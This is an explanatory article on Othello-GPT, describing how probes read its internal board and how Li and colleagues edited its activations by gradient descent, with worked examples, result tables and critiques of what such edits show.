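# Editing a model's internal board by gradient descent on its activations, and how far such edits can be trusted

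## Othello-GPT, its activations and the probes that read its board

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues lists of moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer, like today's large language models, and was trained only on move lists. It was never shown a board or given the rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to study a question about language models in a setting where they could check the answer. A network that predicts sequences well may have stored many correlations between symbols, or it may also keep track of the process that produces the sequences. In Othello that process is a board on which discs appear and change colour, so the question is whether the network works out the board and predicts moves from it.

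Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues adjusted the numbers inside the network until a separate classifier read a different board from them. The network then predicted moves that are legal on the new board. They made the adjustment by gradient descent, which changes many numbers a little at a time in whatever direction lowers an error. This method is powerful enough to push a network into states it never reaches in ordinary play, and it is unclear how much a network in such a state reveals about how it normally works.

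### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require every move to outflank at least one opposing disc. Outflanking means enclosing an unbroken row of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, along a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. The player then turns over all the outflanked discs, in every direction. A player who cannot outflank anything forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

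In the Federation's sample game, White starts with discs on D4 and E5, Black starts with discs on D5 and E4, and Black opens by playing C4. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black, leaving White with one disc, on E5. White can reply at C3, C5 or E3. C3 is legal because the diagonal from it passes through the black disc on D4 to the white disc on E5.

If D4 were white and everything else stayed the same, the legality of four squares would change. White could no longer play C3, because no black disc would lie between it and a white one. White could now play B4, D6 or F4, each of which would trap a single black disc against D4. C5 and E3 would stay legal.

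Li and colleagues describe the rule as a combination of AND and OR. A move is legal if any one of the eight lines radiating from its square (the OR) has opposing discs next to the new disc and a disc of the player's own colour beyond them (the AND). Legality therefore depends on the colours along whole lines, which are hard to track because a move can turn over discs several squares away. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reanalysed the network in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, thought the board was much harder to compute from the moves than a chessboard.

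### The model and its training

Li and colleagues gave the network a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (nobody plays on the four centre squares). Each token identifies the square but not the disc's colour. The network represents each token by a vector of 512 numbers, initially random, so the set-up gave it no information that C4 is next to C5. The vectors pass through 8 layers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives the network's total size as 25.3 million parameters.

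The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. At each point in a game the network predicted the next move, and gradient descent adjusted its weights to make the actual move more probable. Random play contains no strategy, so a network can learn from it at most which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained a second version using a dataset of about 140,000 human championship games.

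On games held out from training, the network trained on random games gave its highest probability to an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network with random weights.

Othello has so many possible games that the network is unlikely to have memorised its games, and Li and colleagues tested this directly. They built a new training set, again of 20 million games, that left out every game beginning with C5 (their square labels are a mirror image of the Federation's). C5 is one of four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The network trained on this set still made illegal top predictions only 0.02% of the time. Some test boards did occur in training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but none of the test sequences were in the training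 set, and the network is never given boards as input.

The 0.01% figure covers only the network's top prediction, so it is easy to read too much into it. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves. That sum grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, close to the end. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, retested the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that its top prediction was legal at 99.94% of positions. After a forfeited turn, the figure was 98.67%. The move list does not mark forfeits, so counting moves to work out whose turn it is gives the wrong player at those positions.

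### Activations, the residual stream and probes

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. In Othello-GPT, a position is a place in the move list, so a game of 20 moves has 20 positions. Each layer produces one 512-number vector at each position.

These vectors belong to what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back:

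$$x_t^{l} = x_t^{l-1} + \text{output of layer } l \text{ at position } t$$

Here $x_t^{l}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $x_t^{0}$ is the vector of the move token. The residual stream is the sum of the token's vector and everything the layers have added so far. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the list but not later ones, and a second step processes each position separately. After layer 8, a final linear map turns the vector at the last position into 60 scores, one per possible move.

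Elhage and colleagues stress that layers communicate only through the residual stream, and that what one layer writes there stays until another removes it. If early layers work out the board and later layers use it, the board must pass through the stream in some form. The stream is therefore the natural place to look for the board and to change it.

To look for it, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. Their probes took one residual stream vector $x$ and returned, for a given square, probabilities that it was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three answers and converts the sums into probabilities:

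$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

Their nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A probe with this step in the middle can detect combinations that no single weighted sum can express, such as "exactly one of these two things is true".

The table gives the percentage of squares that each of Li and colleagues' probes misclassified, by the layer whose output vector the probe used. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong on 52.95% of squares.

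| Layer | Trained on random games, linear | Trained on random games, nonlinear | Untrained, linear | Untrained, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 28.9 | 26.4 |

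The linear probes never got below 20% error, and they did only modestly better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe's error on the trained network fell layer by layer to 1.7%, as one would expect if successive layers were working out the board, but it stayed near 26% on the untrained network. The probe could still reach about 74% accuracy there because random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred, and whether a square is occupied follows from those moves in a simple linear way.

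Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board. They also concluded that no linear probe can read this representation, but Nanda later found that linear probes work very well if their labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

### What a good probe score leaves open

A probe that reads 98.3% of squares correctly shows that the board can be recovered from the activations. To conclude that the network uses a board to predict moves, we must also show that the network, not the probe, computes the board, and that the network's predictions depend on it.

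Nanda illustrates the worry about the probe with an extreme case. A very powerful network used as the probe could extract the list of moves from the activations, play through the game and report a perfect board that the original network never computed. Even small probes can memorise a lot. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from a language model's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same types of probe to predict those tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, which it could only have memorised. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random tags.

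Li and colleagues used an untrained network to check whether their nonlinear probe was computing the board itself, and it is a fairly good control. If the probe could compute the board from any rough trace of the moves, it should have succeeded on the untrained network too. It failed, so the trained network does most of the computation. The probe could still be using information from the network to carry out a last step that the network itself never takes. Nanda suspected that the probe did this by combining whose turn it was with whose disc stood on the square.

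A probe may also pick up something simpler that correlates with the board. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists such spurious correlates among the reasons probe accuracy can mislead. In Othello, an obvious candidate is a record of which player placed each disc, which would match much of the board even if it ignored all flips.

Garg trained predictors on summaries of the move list, without using Othello-GPT. He wanted to find the accuracy a predictor can reach without computing any flips, which he calls a floor. A predictor given only the move number and the square's location is right 62% of the time. Adding which squares the players used in the last four moves raises this to 66%. A predictor given, for every square, whether a player has moved there, which player, and how long ago reaches 80%. About 46% of squares are empty, and this predictor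 gets nearly all of them right. It is right on 64% of the occupied squares, which make up the other 54%, so its total accuracy is about 80%.

Li and colleagues' best linear probe was right on 79.6% of squares. Placement alone would give almost exactly the same accuracy, so this score is not evidence that the network computes flips. Garg's linear probe for black and white did worse, at 74%.

For probes above the floor, Garg reports how much of the remaining distance they cover:

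$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board completely. Garg's nonlinear probe scored 89%, covering 45% of the distance from floor to ceiling, but he trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used. Their score of 98.3% would cover roughly nine tenths of the distance, if results from the two sets of positions are comparable. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, Garg's linear probe covered 92% of the distance. Garg points out that a summary that guessed at flips by rule of thumb would set a higher floor, and nobody knows how much higher. Even so, it is hard to see how placement could account for scores near 98%, so the trained network's activations very probably encode the effects of flips.

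### Information that a network does not use

None of this shows that the network uses the board when it predicts a move, and examples from language models give reason for caution. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to read a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They erased every direction the probes relied on, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Probes had read fine-grained parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and erasing them cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Probes had also read the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing those did not reduce word prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues allow that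 earlier layers may have already used the phrase boundaries, but the layers after the erasure evidently did not depend on them.

A network can carry information that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, nearly as often as from models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this came from word vectors that had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, the accuracy for one type of model dropped from 82% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Othello-GPT began with random vectors, which rules out the biggest source of unneeded information in that study, but not every source.

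Recent work on larger language models suggests the same thing. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer picked the right answer out of about fifty candidates 74% of the time on trials where the model had answered wrongly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads whether Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct treats a statement as true. They split the activations into separate features and compared the features that weigh most in the probe with those the model's answer is most sensitive to. Only about one in eight appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

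Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, so it would be odd for it to compute the colours of 64 squares and not use them. This is suggestive but not proof, and a better probe score would not make it proof. Garg acknowledges that his own method does not test whether the model uses the colours.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the board information in its activations by changing that information and seeing how its predictions change. For example, after Black opens at C4, a researcher can leave the move list as it is, alter the activation until a probe reads D4 as white, and let the remaining layers run. If those layers predict moves from the board that the probe reads, the network should stop predicting C3 and start predicting B4, D6 and F4. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 2,000 positions, using gradient descent against their nonlinear probes to alter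 the activations.

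## How gradient descent edits an activation until the probe reports a new board

Gradient descent usually trains a network's weights, but Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board by applying it to an activation. They kept the weights of the network and the probe fixed and adjusted the activation's 512 numbers to reduce the mismatch between the probe's output and a board they had chosen.

### The update rule

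The moves played so far produce a board $B$. Li and colleagues pick a target board $B'$, which is $B$ with one square changed, and apply this update several times:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

- $x$ is the activation, and $x'$ is the activation after one step. The next step starts from $x'$.
- $p(x)$ is the probe's output, the probabilities that a square is black, white or empty.
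- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, here the cross-entropy. For one square, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the state on the target board, so it is near zero when the probe is confident in that state.
- $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial x$ is the gradient, a list of 512 numbers. Each gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the matching number in $x$ rose.
- $\alpha$ is the step size.

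The minus sign moves the activation in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Kenneth Li explains in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) that each of the 64 squares has its own probe. Changing one disc therefore only requires following the gradient of one small classifier, which is called a gradient edit.

### One step with numbers

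Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, $x = (1, 0)$, and that a linear probe has to choose only between black and white. Such a probe needs a single weight vector $w$. It computes the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ and converts it into a probability of black:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

With $w = (-2, 1)$ the weighted sum is $-2$, and the probability of black is 0.12. Let the target be black. The loss is then $-\log p(x)$, and its gradient is

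$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = -(1 - p(x))\,w = -0.88 \times (-2, 1) = (1.76, -0.88)$$

One step with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives

$$x' = (1, 0) - 0.5 \times (1.76, -0.88) = (0.12, 0.44)$$

The weighted sum is now 0.20 and the probability of black is 0.55, so the probe's prediction has switched from white to black. This single step moved the activation by $(-0.88, 0.44)$, a distance of 0.98, which is about its original length of 1.

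A second step raises the probability to 0.79 and a third to 0.86, by which point the activation has moved a distance of 1.7 times its original length. The steps get shorter because the factor $1 - p(x)$ shrinks. They never reach zero, because the probability never reaches 1, so whoever runs the edit has to decide what probability is high enough to stop.

Every step in this example is a multiple of $w$, so the result is $x$ plus some multiple of $w$, which we could have added in one step without gradient descent. The edit does not change the part of the activation at right angles to $w$. For instance, $x_1 + 2x_2$ equals 1 before the edit and after every step. If the network stored some other fact in that quantity, the edit would not disturb it. A linear probe with three classes has three weight vectors, so the direction of the steps can shift a little as the probabilities change, but the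 activation stays in the plane through $x$ spanned by the differences between those vectors.

### Probes with a hidden layer

Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes, so the direction of the edit depends on the starting activation. A hidden unit in the probe contributes nothing to the gradient when ReLU sets its output to zero. Two activations that switch on different hidden units can therefore get different edit directions, and the direction can change partway through an edit if a step switches a unit on or off.

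For example, a probe with two hidden units could compute a score for black of

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

which is the size of the difference between the two numbers. At $(1, 0)$ the score rises fastest in the direction $(1, -1)$. At $(0, 1)$ it rises fastest in exactly the opposite direction, $(-1, 1)$. No single vector would do for both.

Something similar probably happens in Othello-GPT. Nanda found that the network's activations encode "mine" and "yours" linearly. If so, turning a disc black means pushing the activation towards "mine" when Black is to move and towards "yours" when White is. A nonlinear probe trained on the labels "black" and "white" can provide both directions, whereas a linear probe with those labels provides only one. Li and colleagues used those labels, so they needed a probe that could provide both.

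A nonlinear probe also makes the edit harder to interpret. With a linear probe, a researcher can study the one direction that the edit adds. A gradient edit through a nonlinear probe may follow a different path at every position, and the researcher doesn't choose that path. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) added one vector per layer instead of taking repeated gradient steps, which they considered much simpler and easier to interpret.

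### Editing layer by layer

The update rule changes one activation, but the network computes many. In a game of 20 moves, 8 layers and 20 positions make 160 activations. Li and colleagues edit only the last position, because the network predicts the next move from there, and they edit it at several layers in turn. With layer 4 as the start layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the network normally up to the end of layer 4.
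2. Apply the update to the activation at the last position until the probe for layer 4 reports the target board.
3. Put the edited activation in place of the original and run layer 5.
4. Edit the output of layer 5 in the same way, and continue, one layer and one edit at a time, up to layer 8.
5. Let the final linear map turn the edited output of layer 8 into scores for the 60 moves.

This changes 5 of the 160 activations. The move list stays the same, and so do the other 19 positions.

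Li and colleagues repeat the edit at successive layers because a single edit tends not to last. In one game they describe, they turned the disc on C4 black after layer 5, but when they ran layer 6 and probed its output, the disc had its original colour again. They edited it again at layer 6 and at the layers after that, and eventually the later layers stopped restoring it. They do not count how often later layers undo an edit.

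Li and colleagues attribute the restored disc to information that the edit leaves unchanged. Attention in layer 6 reads from earlier positions, where the activations still reflect the game as it was actually played, so the layer can write evidence for the old colour back into the residual stream.

Another possible cause is that Li and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer. An edit that produces the intended reading from the layer 5 probe may not produce it from the layer 6 probe, even if layer 6 does nothing to the disc. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the network changed its moves, and the moves don't depend on any probe. They suggest that the network may still use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or may repair its own computation.

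Researchers have observed such repair in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer at a time and found that another layer often compensated for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, across model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Both teams removed a component, whereas Li and colleagues changed what an activation encodes, so the comparison is loose. In Othello-GPT, rereading the earlier positions seems enough to explain the repair.

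Choosing the start layer involves a trade-off. If the edits start too early, they change activations in which the network has not yet computed the board reliably. If they start too late, the probes still report the target board, but too few layers remain to compute which moves are legal on it. Li and colleagues name layer 4 as the best start layer in their main results and layer 5 in an appendix.

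Late edits do worse, which is mild evidence that the network computes its moves from the new board. If the optimiser were only pushing the activation towards higher scores for the right moves, editing just the last layers should have been enough.

### Protecting the other squares

One activation encodes all 64 squares, so an edit meant for D4 may also change the network's record of E4. To prevent this, Li and colleagues tried adding a term to the loss. If $s$ is the square to change and $r$ stands for each of the other 63, the extended loss is

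$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_s(p_s(x), B'(s)) + \beta \sum_{r \neq s} \mathcal{L}_r(p_r(x), B(r))$$

The new term grows when the probes for the other squares stop reporting the original board. Its weight is $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0$ the other squares have no effect on the optimisation. The table gives the average number of errors per position over 1,000 positions, with edits starting at layer 5. An error is a move that the network's top predictions wrongly include or leave out, judged by the target board.

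| $\beta$ | Errors per position |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the term does not clearly help, which understates the case against it. Only one of the nine positive values of $\beta$ did better than no protection, and its advantage of 0.03 amounts to about 30 errors over the whole set. The neighbouring value, $\beta = 0.2$, gave the worst result in the table.

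The good result without protection suggests that changing one disc does little damage to the others, at least as measured by legal moves. The jump from 0.77 to 0.19 between neighbouring values is harder to explain. Li and colleagues say, without giving figures, that the edit is robust to the choice of optimiser, step size and number of steps, but it does not look robust to $\beta$.

### Earlier edits of this kind in language models

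*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) ran gradient descent on activations through a probe before Li and colleagues did. It used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The aim was to find out how the network makes verbs agree with their subjects when other nouns come in between. The researchers trained probes to read from the network's internal state whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. The probe on the upper layer's memory cell was right 91% of the time on sentences where the LSTM went on to rate the correct verb as more likely, and 65% of the time where it rated the wrong verb as more likely. In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the information about number often seemed to be faulty from the subject onwards.

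They therefore paused the LSTM after the subject, computed the gradient of the probe's error with respect to the activations, and adjusted the activations slightly to move the probe's output towards the correct answer. They then ran the network on the rest of the sentence. The share of sentences in which it gave the correct verb the higher probability rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On versions of the same sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The test had 41 original sentences and 369 random versions, so the gains were 3 and 18 sentences.

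After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited LSTM scored "suggest" slightly higher than the correct "suggests". The edit made "suggests" score clearly higher and hardly changed the scores for the words between the subject and the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues also found that editing did not strongly change how well the network predicted ordinary text.

The effect of this one edit lasted to the end of the sentence and in places grew stronger, unlike that of the edit to the disc on C4. The difference in architecture probably explains this. An LSTM's only information about earlier words is in the state it carries forward, and Giulianelli and colleagues edited that state in both layers. A transformer can also attend to earlier, unedited positions.

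Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, came closer to the Othello experiment by using more than one possible target for the edit. They used BERT and sentences with two possible structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", the missing word is "were" if the woman saw both falling, and "was" if the dog's fall is a separate statement. Their probes predicted the sentence's grammatical tree from its words' activations. "Distance" probes predicted how far apart two words are in the tree, and "depth" probes predicted how far each word is from the top.

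For each sentence, they picked one of the two trees and ran gradient descent on the activations until the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 updates in a row. The remaining layers then finished the computation. They edited only one layer, but they edited it across the whole sentence, so no position was left with the old structure.

When Tucker and colleagues used a three-layer distance probe, edits towards the plural tree made plural verbs more probable, as they had hoped. The effect was significant at layers 6 to 14, among others. Edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also read the trees well. In a second BERT model, trained to answer questions, no probe produced a consistent effect. They took this as a hint, though not proof, that the second model does not use sentence structure.

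Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that an activation may hold the same information twice. If the probe reads one copy and the later layers use the other, the gradient changes only the probe's copy, so the probe reports the new structure but the model's behavior doesn't change. Tucker and colleagues found signs of such duplication in BERT. In a question-answering model, each half of the activation held nearly as much information about word depth as the whole.

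To fix this, they hid a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, so the probe had to learn to use every copy. These "dropout probes" were somewhat worse at reading sentence structure, but edits through them changed the question-answering model's output on all three sets of ambiguous sentences. Such edits still did not change the output of two other models, which were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

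So a failed gradient edit is weak evidence, because the probe may have led the optimiser to change the wrong copy of the board. The edits to Othello-GPT did change its moves, so this objection does not affect the main result. However, a duplicate copy could be another reason the old disc came back after one edit.

In the BERT experiment, both trees fit the sentence, so the edit moved the model between two readings it might have reached by itself. Tucker, Qian and Levy use this to distinguish their method from adversarial attacks, which it otherwise resembles. Othello lacks this advantage because the moves completely determine the board, so any other target board contradicts the moves the network has just read.

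### How far the activation moves

Li and colleagues do not report how far their edits moved the activations at any layer, and nothing in their loss limits that distance. The $\beta$ term holds the other probes' readings in place, but an activation could give the intended reading on all 64 probes and still be very different from anything the network produces in an ordinary game.

The Othello paper lists techniques for steering a language model's text as relatives of its own method. Those techniques optimise for both a wanted property and fluency, and the fluency goal keeps the text close to normal. The Othello edit has no equivalent of the fluency goal.

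Work on language models suggests that the distance matters. In one experiment, Tucker and colleagues (2022) used gradient edits to give the question-answering model the correct structure of difficult sentences, which generally improved its answers. But with the highest dropout rates, answers got worse when the optimiser pushed the probe's loss to the lowest values. Tucker and colleagues suspected that these edits had moved activations outside the natural distribution, the set of activations the model produces on ordinary inputs, but they did not test this.

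Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, applied almost the same update rule to language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using a nonlinear classifier to change the tone or style of argument in the models' output. More steps improved the result when the steps were small, but repeated large steps degraded the text. Their loss used the classifier's raw scores instead of probabilities, so the gradient did not automatically shrink as the classifier became confident. They reduced the step size at each iteration for stability. For single-step edits, they searched for the largest $\alpha$ at which another language model still judged the text coherent.

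An edit that goes too far in a language model may produce visibly broken text. But Othello-GPT outputs only 60 scores, which could match the target board perfectly even if the edited activations never occur in play.

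## What the model predicted on 2,000 edited positions

Each of the 2,000 test cases consisted of an unfinished game, one square and a new state for that square. Li and colleagues ran the network on the game's moves, edited its activations towards the board with that square changed, and compared the moves it then predicted with the legal moves on the changed board.

Half of the target boards could arise in legal play from a different list of moves, and the rest could not arise in any game. For example, a five-disc board can occur only after Black's opening move, which always leaves four black discs and one white. If Black opens at C4 and the edit turns D4 white, the board has three black discs and two white, so no game could reach it.

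Li and colleagues included impossible boards to test whether the probes, rather than the network, compute the board. No sequence of legal moves leads to an impossible board, so a network that stored only sequences probably could not predict the right moves for one.

The sources disagree about whether the test cases only changed the colours of discs. Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient gives two disconnected blocks of discs as an example of an impossible board. Recolouring a disc cannot split a block, so this example requires emptying or filling a square. But Nanda and colleagues write that the original tests only changed colours. They may have meant just the reachable boards, since their own benchmark had 1,000 cases.

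### The error count and the results

Let $L$ be the set of legal moves on the target board and $N$ the number of moves in it. Let $T$ be the $N$ moves to which the network gives its highest scores. The error for one case is the number of false positives plus the number of false negatives:

$$\text{error} = |T \setminus L| + |L \setminus T|$$

In the example with D4 turned white, White can legally play B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4, so $N = 5$. Suppose the network's top five moves after the edit are B4, C3, C5, D6 and E3. C3 is a false positive and F4 is a false negative, so the error is 2.

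The table gives the average error per position, with edits starting at layer 4. For the "no edit" column, Li and colleagues compared the network's unedited predictions against the target board.

| Target boards | Gradient edit | No edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in legal play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Unreachable | 0.06 | 2.59 |

$T$ and $L$ are the same size, so each wrong move in $T$ takes the place of a legal one and adds two to the error. An average error of 0.12 over the 1,000 reachable positions therefore means about 60 wrong moves, in at most 60 positions. The network's top moves were exactly the legal moves on the target board in at least 94% of the reachable cases and at least 97% of the unreachable ones.

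The network evidently did no worse on the impossible boards, which counts against the idea that it stores only sequences. Its slightly lower error on them probably means little, because the two sets contain different positions.

On average, the edits changed the legality of only 2.12 squares, so the network usually had to adjust a few predictions and keep the rest. The error with no edit is higher than 2.12, probably because of how errors are counted. In the C4 example, the unedited network would rank C3, C5 and E3 highest, because they are legal on the real board. The measure still takes its top five moves, and the other two are little more than guesses. If neither is B4, D6 or F4, there are three false positives and three false negatives, an error of 6, although only four squares changed legality.

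Nanda and colleagues reran the gradient edit on 1,000 cases and again found an average error of 0.12, compared with 2.723 with no edit. The edit worked equally well for emptying a square that held a disc, with an error of 0.11 compared with 2.73.

### Measures that look at probabilities

The top-$N$ count uses only the ranking of the moves. If the edited network gives each of the five legal moves a probability of 0.15 and the illegal move C3 a probability of 0.14, the error is 0, even though C3 is almost as likely as each legal move.

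In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues counted every move with a probability above $1/(2N)$ as a prediction, where $N$ is the number of legal moves. With five legal moves the threshold is 0.1, so C3 would have counted as an error. By this measure, the average number of errors after editing was 0.22 for reachable boards and 0.18 for unreachable ones, against 2.23 and 1.76 with no edit. About a tenth of the errors therefore remained, compared with 4% and 2% in the final version. The earlier results also used a different start layer, and the test cases may have changed too, so the measure may not account for the whole difference. The edit does well by either measure, but it looks closer to perfect in the final figures.

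The earlier version also reports edits made using linear probes with the labels "black" and "white". These edits did worse than no edit, whichever layer they started from.

Li and colleagues supplement the error count with F1 scores and KL divergences. F1 combines the share of predicted moves that are legal with the share of legal moves that the network predicts. When both sets have $N$ members, it reduces to

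$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{\text{error}}{2N}$$

An error of 2 gives an F1 of 0.8 with five legal moves and 0.9 with ten, because F1 scales the error by the number of legal moves. This can make a poor edit look good. With ten legal moves, an error of 2.68, the average on the reachable boards without any edit, gives an F1 of 0.87.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so it can register differences that the ranking hides. For a network trained on random moves, a natural reference gives each legal move a probability of $1/N$. The divergence of the network's probabilities $p$ from that reference is

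$$\sum_{m \in L} \frac{1}{N} \log \frac{1/N}{p(m)}$$

This is zero only if the network spreads all its probability evenly over the legal moves. In the case where C3 gets 0.14, it is $\log(0.20/0.15)$, or about 0.29, while the top-$N$ error is 0.

### Where the edits should start

Li and colleagues repeated the benchmark with different start layers. Errors were lowest when the edits started at layer 4, which means editing the outputs of five layers. They think later starts do worse because too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves.

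The sweep cannot fully separate this reason from the simpler explanation that a later start means fewer edits. A single edit tends not to last, and an edit that starts at layer 7 changes only two activations, so it might fail because it starts too late or because it changes too few activations.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time, so the number of edits stayed the same. They trained their own 8-layer network and used a linear probe for "mine" and "yours". At a point where a game could continue with either of two moves, they ran the network on one continuation and edited its activations to match the board after the other. They then compared the network's scores with its ordinary scores for that other board, averaging the similarity over 50 games. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.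 Edits to the last two layers had no apparent effect, although the probes there were right on 99.5% of squares. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation of why late edits fail.

In a later paper, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg report that editing a single layer had some effect in the original experiment, but less than editing several. They again attribute the weaker effect to the unedited earlier positions. They suggest that a method that edited every position at one layer might work as well as repeated edits, but say it has yet to be invented.

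The appendix names layer 5, not layer 4, as the best layer to start editing, probably because its table is left over from the earlier version of the 2022 paper. In that version, the best start was layer 5, with an error of 0.22 on reachable boards. The appendix gives the same error for an edit that doesn't protect the other squares ($\beta = 0$). If the table is left over, its errors use the older measure and can't be compared with the 0.12 in the main results. The discrepancy might also come from a difference in layer numbering. The same appendix advises against editing more than five layers, which is the number edited when starting at layer 4.

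### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used the edit to find out which discs a particular prediction depends on. They take a legal move $m$ and record its probability $p_0(m)$ in a normal run. Then they go through the occupied squares one at a time, edit the activations so that the disc on square $s$ changes colour, and record the new probability $p_s(m)$. The score for the square is

$$S_s = p_0(m) - p_s(m)$$

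A high score means the move becomes less likely when that disc changes colour. Subtracting the board's average from each score and colouring the squares by the result gives a "latent saliency map". It is called "latent" because the method changes the network's internal activations and leaves its input alone. Mapping a board with 20 discs takes one normal run and 20 edited ones.

For the network trained on random games, the highest scores fell on the discs that make the move legal. Changing other discs usually made little difference. The maps for the network trained on championship games also highlighted many discs that don't affect whether the move is legal. Li and colleagues find this unsurprising, because expert players choose moves by looking at the whole board.

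That reading is plausible, but the edits may also have been less precise. The nonlinear probes' lowest error rate was 9.4% of squares on the championship network, compared with 1.7% on the network trained on random games. An edit made through a less accurate probe may change more than the intended disc, which would also spread high scores across the board.

Because of the rules of the game, the method can give a low score to a disc that a move flips. Suppose White can play A1 because B1 and C1 are black and D1 is white, with E1 empty. Changing B1 to white or D1 to black makes the move illegal. Changing C1 to white leaves it legal, since A1 would still trap B1 against C1. The map therefore gives C1 a low score, although playing A1 on the unedited board flips that disc.

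If A1 also traps a black disc on A2 against a white disc on A3, no single change of colour makes the move illegal, because breaking either the row or the column leaves the other intact. All these discs can then get low scores, even though the move is legal only if at least one of the two lines is intact. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it for future research. An obvious remedy would be to change discs in both lines at once.

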